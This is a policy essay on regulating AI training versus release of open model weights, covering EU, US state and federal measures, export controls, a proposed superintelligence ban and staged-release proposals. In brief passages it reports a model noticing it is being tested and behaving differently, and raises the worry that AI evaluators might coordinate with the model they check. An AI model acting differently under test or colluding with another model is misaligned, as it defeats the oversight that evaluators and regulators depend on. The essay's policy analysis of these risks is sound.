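Forbidding training can prevent many harmless models from being built in order to stop one dangerous one. To extend the earlier example, suppose companies propose 20 training runs, and officials can't tell beforehand which will produce dangerous models. Nineteen would produce harmless models worth 14 units each if published. One would produce a dangerous model worth 10 units if kept private, with a 10 per cent chance of causing D units of harm. If officials allow all 20 runs and then keep the dangerous model private, the total value is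 276 − 0.1D. If they forbid all 20, it is zero. Forbidding them all is therefore better only if D is above 2,760, even though the dangerous model alone is not worth building once D passes 100.

This assumes that tests on the finished models always identify the dangerous one. If they miss it half the time, and its developer then publishes it, the total falls to 278 − 0.55D, and forbidding all 20 is better when D is above about 505. The case for controlling training therefore gets stronger as the tests get worse.

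MIRI argued that tests cannot reliably rule out a capability, even after training, because users later find new ways to get more out of a model. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and MIRI considered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a striking early example. MIRI argued that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

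Mistakes about training and mistakes about release also have different consequences. If officials wrongly forbid a model's publication, the developer can still offer it as a service, and researchers can keep testing it until officials change their minds. If they wrongly forbid its training, nobody ever gets the evidence that they were wrong. If they wrongly allow training, they may still be able to block release before the model does any harm, provided it has done none inside the company, but they can't undo publication once they have wrongly allowed it.

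### Who can be held to account

Only a few companies can train leading models, and a government can punish them through their buildings, bank accounts and managers. Many more people can publish a model, because anyone who has downloaded one can alter it and post the result under another name, possibly without the original developer knowing. A licence gives the developer little control over what people do with the model. For example, *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

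It is also unclear when the original developer would have to pay for the harm. Mishcon de Reya finds no precedent on whether a company would be negligent if it published a model that later enabled a large attack. It expects courts and regulators to give more weight to how foreseeable the harm was and what the model could do than to how the company licensed it. That would favour a rule based on dangerous capabilities over one that treated all open models alike.

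Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours targeting the firms that give people access to models instead, because they are often best placed to prevent misuse. A company that runs open models for customers can monitor their requests, just as a closed developer can. But no such company is involved when a criminal runs the weights on a private computer. This approach could reduce casual misuse of open models, but it is no substitute for stopping the publication of a very dangerous one.

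### What current laws attach to

Most of the law that now applies to powerful models requires companies to assess and disclose risks. It rarely forbids them to build or publish anything.

| Measure | What triggers it | Can officials block a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the European market, with extra duties above about 10^25 operations | Yes, once it is on the market | The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026 |
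| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developing similarly large models | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad | Yes, by refusing a licence | Restrictions on two Anthropic models imposed in June 2026, later lifted |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A developer's decision to take part | Not formally | Detailed framework finished but still unpublished in October |
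| Sanders–Casar bill | Training with at least 10^25 operations, or building superintelligence | Yes, before training and before release | Proposed in September 2026 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties. A voluntary code helps companies comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code puts more weight on safeguards before release for open models, because developers can hardly monitor them afterwards.

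The Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives it serious power over a service, but a recall order would not delete weights from anyone's computer. The Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover one that a company uses only for its own research. The news site Forkast reports that the Commission has sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

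California's law covers more of what companies do internally. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model internally and from theft of unreleased weights. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. However, the plan can be weak, and the state cannot stop a developer from training or publishing a model just because the model is dangerous.

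New York's legislature originally went further and voted to forbid large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 only after the sponsors agreed to drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. The ban would have been the clearest example in American law of an intermediate zone, because a developer could have kept a model it was not allowed to release.

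In Congress, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes another approach to governing the largest developers, in which independent organisations would verify their safety work. The act is still a draft, so companies do not have to follow it.

### Export law and published weights

American export controls treat published material more leniently than private material. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but it exempted published weights, as Gomes explains. Oddly, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in China, but could have posted them online without one for anyone to download, including that laboratory.

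Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces exemptions like this one to the American constitution's protection of free access to information. Exempting a textbook makes sense, since a government gains little by keeping it from foreigners who can buy it in any shop. The case is weaker for weights, because the developer decides whether they become public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule on closed weights in May 2025.

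The government therefore had no rule written for models when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that the law allows this, because users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But export law does not treat it as an export to show a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from that version.

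A company sued over the order on 23 June. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, so the dispute did not produce a clear rule for the next model.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints". Chips are the obvious chokepoint because a rival needs them to train a model before it can publish the weights.

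### Requests to delay

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the order, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order must not be read as creating mandatory licensing.

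In practice, companies may find the government's requests hard to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the government, could use it at first (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Two weeks earlier, the government had effectively shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

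Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were choosing who could use a new model with "No law. No process. No oversight." In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted two anonymous sources who also said the government was deciding which companies got access. A White House official denied that it approves releases. The detailed framework might have settled the matter, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finished it in August and not released it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covered.

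The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold models back from British testers, to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That might give American defenders a small head start. But Britain's AISI has produced some of the best independent evidence on what these models can do, and a government deciding which ones are too dangerous to release needs more of it.

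All these requests concerned who could use a finished model. None of them stopped a company from training one.

### When one country acts alone

A country can't stop foreigners from publishing weights, as the United States found in July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over Moonshot's alleged distillation of American models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the government to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which would restrict what American companies could sell them.

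Such measures can hurt a company, and the threat of them might deter its next release. The government could also order American websites to remove the weights and forbid American businesses to use them. But people could keep copies they had already downloaded, and foreign websites could still offer the weights. Uren opposed a ban because open models are cheap, can run on a customer's own hardware and have helped defenders, as they did at Hugging Face.

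An essay in Just Security argues that a ban on American open models probably would not slow China down, and that universities, start-ups and governments around the world would build on Chinese models instead. Another essay in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check who was downloading their models, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. It argues for judging each model separately instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

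Only the Chinese government can directly control what Chinese companies publish, and it has its own reasons to do so. Uren reported that it was considering export restrictions on open models. He doubted that it would long tolerate companies publishing increasingly powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. He thought the period of frequent, highly capable releases was ending, but it had not ended by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

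A rule on training can do some good even if only one country adopts it, because some of the danger comes from that country's own developers. An American law that made OpenAI contain its test models properly could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whatever China did. But if the danger is that someone will publish a model that helps people make weapons, an American pause on training may only change who publishes it first.

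The United States could also lose its lead by pausing. If foreign rivals are 5 months behind and continue at the same speed, a 12-month pause would leave them 7 months ahead. They might slow down without new American models to distil, or without American chips, but nobody knows by how much.

### A bill to stop at building

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban building superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death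 penalty".

The bill would also pause development of any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. If Congress never paid for the staff, the pause could last indefinitely. Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

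Once the pause was over, even this bill would leave room for models that could be built but not released. The department could accept a company's plan for a model that fell short of superintelligence, let the company train it, and then refuse to let the public have it. Only superintelligence would remain banned in all circumstances.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on how strictly officials read its definitions. The best existing models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a literal reading might ban some of them. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify themselves. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign. That would leave officials room to judge, whereas a ban would probably cover models that companies sell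 today.

The sponsors want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do only if nobody had published the weights.

Sanders argues that companies which admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their products more advanced. Some of their own staff agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would take effect without them.

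The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti considered its chances poor in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Forkast noted that it had no cosponsors. Trump had told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Publishing once society is ready

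Other proposals accept that companies will build dangerous models and try to decide when it becomes safe to publish them. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, worked out a procedure in *Thoughts on open source AI*, the 2023 essay that borrows from coordinated disclosure in computer security. It has four steps:

1. Evaluators look for serious new harms that the model would make possible. They can retrain it, connect it to other tools and use the best closed model to help them.
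2. They disclose those harms to a government, an outside monitor or the people who would be affected. Marks leaves open which.
3. The developer works with others to protect society. If the model writes convincing fraudulent emails, for example, someone has to make a reliable detector widely available.
4. Once someone has certified that society can cope with everyone having the model, the developer may publish it.

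The procedure is very short for a weak model. Marks thought Llama 2 probably made no serious new harm possible, so Meta would have had nothing to fix before releasing it. But if a model could explain to an untrained person how to make a new virus, society might have to force DNA suppliers to check their orders, or shut down those that don't, before the model is released.

Unlike a security researcher who finds a flaw, an AI developer under this procedure cannot set a deadline for repairs. Marks recognizes that this gives companies with vulnerable systems less reason to hurry, and that their delays could keep the model from ever being published. He suggests that governments might fine companies that delay. He also thinks the repairs are worth making even if nobody plans to publish the model, because a hostile AI could otherwise exploit the same weaknesses later.

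Controlling release is appealing partly because it focuses the argument on a specific danger. If evaluators show that a model can design a new virus, its developer can't dismiss the finding by saying that openness generally makes people safer. Critics also can't block a release over a vague fear when evaluators find nothing dangerous.

Marks only half endorses his own proposal, mainly because he doubts that evaluators would find everything. They would have much the same tools as the public, but millions of users would have far more time to experiment. The model might also become dangerous after publication if someone combines it with a closed model that did not exist during the tests. He also worries that evaluators would rely on AI systems with subtle faults, and that those systems might even coordinate with the model they were checking.

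### Release in tiers

The think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes in *Beyond the Binary* that developers restrict access to each model according to its risk. Anyone could download most models. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without receiving its weights.

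Sandboxes are much safer than restricted downloads. Once a researcher has the weights, the developer depends on that researcher's security, and Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week of being released this way. Checking researchers' credentials would not be enough for a model whose publication could kill thousands of people.

The centre wants government AI safety institutes to help set the thresholds, because companies disagree about what is safe to publish. It points out that Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, and kept its weights private. Less than a week after Opus 4 came out, DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure the danger Anthropic had warned about, so DeepSeek's model may have been less useful for making weapons. However, no common standard required anyone to check before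 the model was published.

*Beyond the Binary* also considers whether some models will become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. It accepts that restricting access in this way may be the safest course.

### A ban with extra steps?

A commenter on Marks's essay objected that his procedure would effectively ban the publication of general-purpose models, even ones far behind the frontier. The commenter argued that evaluators could never show that a model made no new harm possible, because the tests would allow retraining, extra tools and help from the best closed models. The commenter also argued that, with so many people altering and republishing models, only companies as rich as Meta could afford to have theirs evaluated, and that nobody would have much reason to build the defences or certify that they were good enough.

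Marks replied that he meant the rule for foundation models, the large general-purpose ones that others adapt, and that it could apply only to models trained with more than some amount of computing power. This threshold would exempt hobbyists, but it would also exempt anyone who used very little computing power to retrain a published model that had passed its evaluation and make it dangerous. Evaluators would have to anticipate such retraining when they tested the original model.

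Another commenter estimated a chance of perhaps 1 to 5 per cent that a sudden improvement in such methods would make a published model dangerous, and suggested that people might accept that risk. Accepting it seems reasonable if the worst result is more online fraud, but not if it is a pandemic.

In the essay, Marks had already conceded part of the objection. If models become catastrophically dangerous within a few years and nobody can build defences in time, he wrote, his procedure amounts to a ban "with extra steps". But if supporters of open models are right that dangerous abilities will arrive slowly, it amounts to evaluating a model and then publishing it. The two sides could therefore agree on the procedure even if they disagree about how soon models will become dangerous.

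That is a good answer for anyone who trusts the evaluators, but it doesn't deal with their incentives. An official will probably lose their job if they approve a model that later helps cause a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice if they keep asking for more tests on a harmless one. One remedy is to give the evaluators a deadline, even though the defenders have none. If they found no serious new danger within, say, 90 days, the developer could publish. If they found one, they would have to name it, so the developer would know what society had to fix before release.
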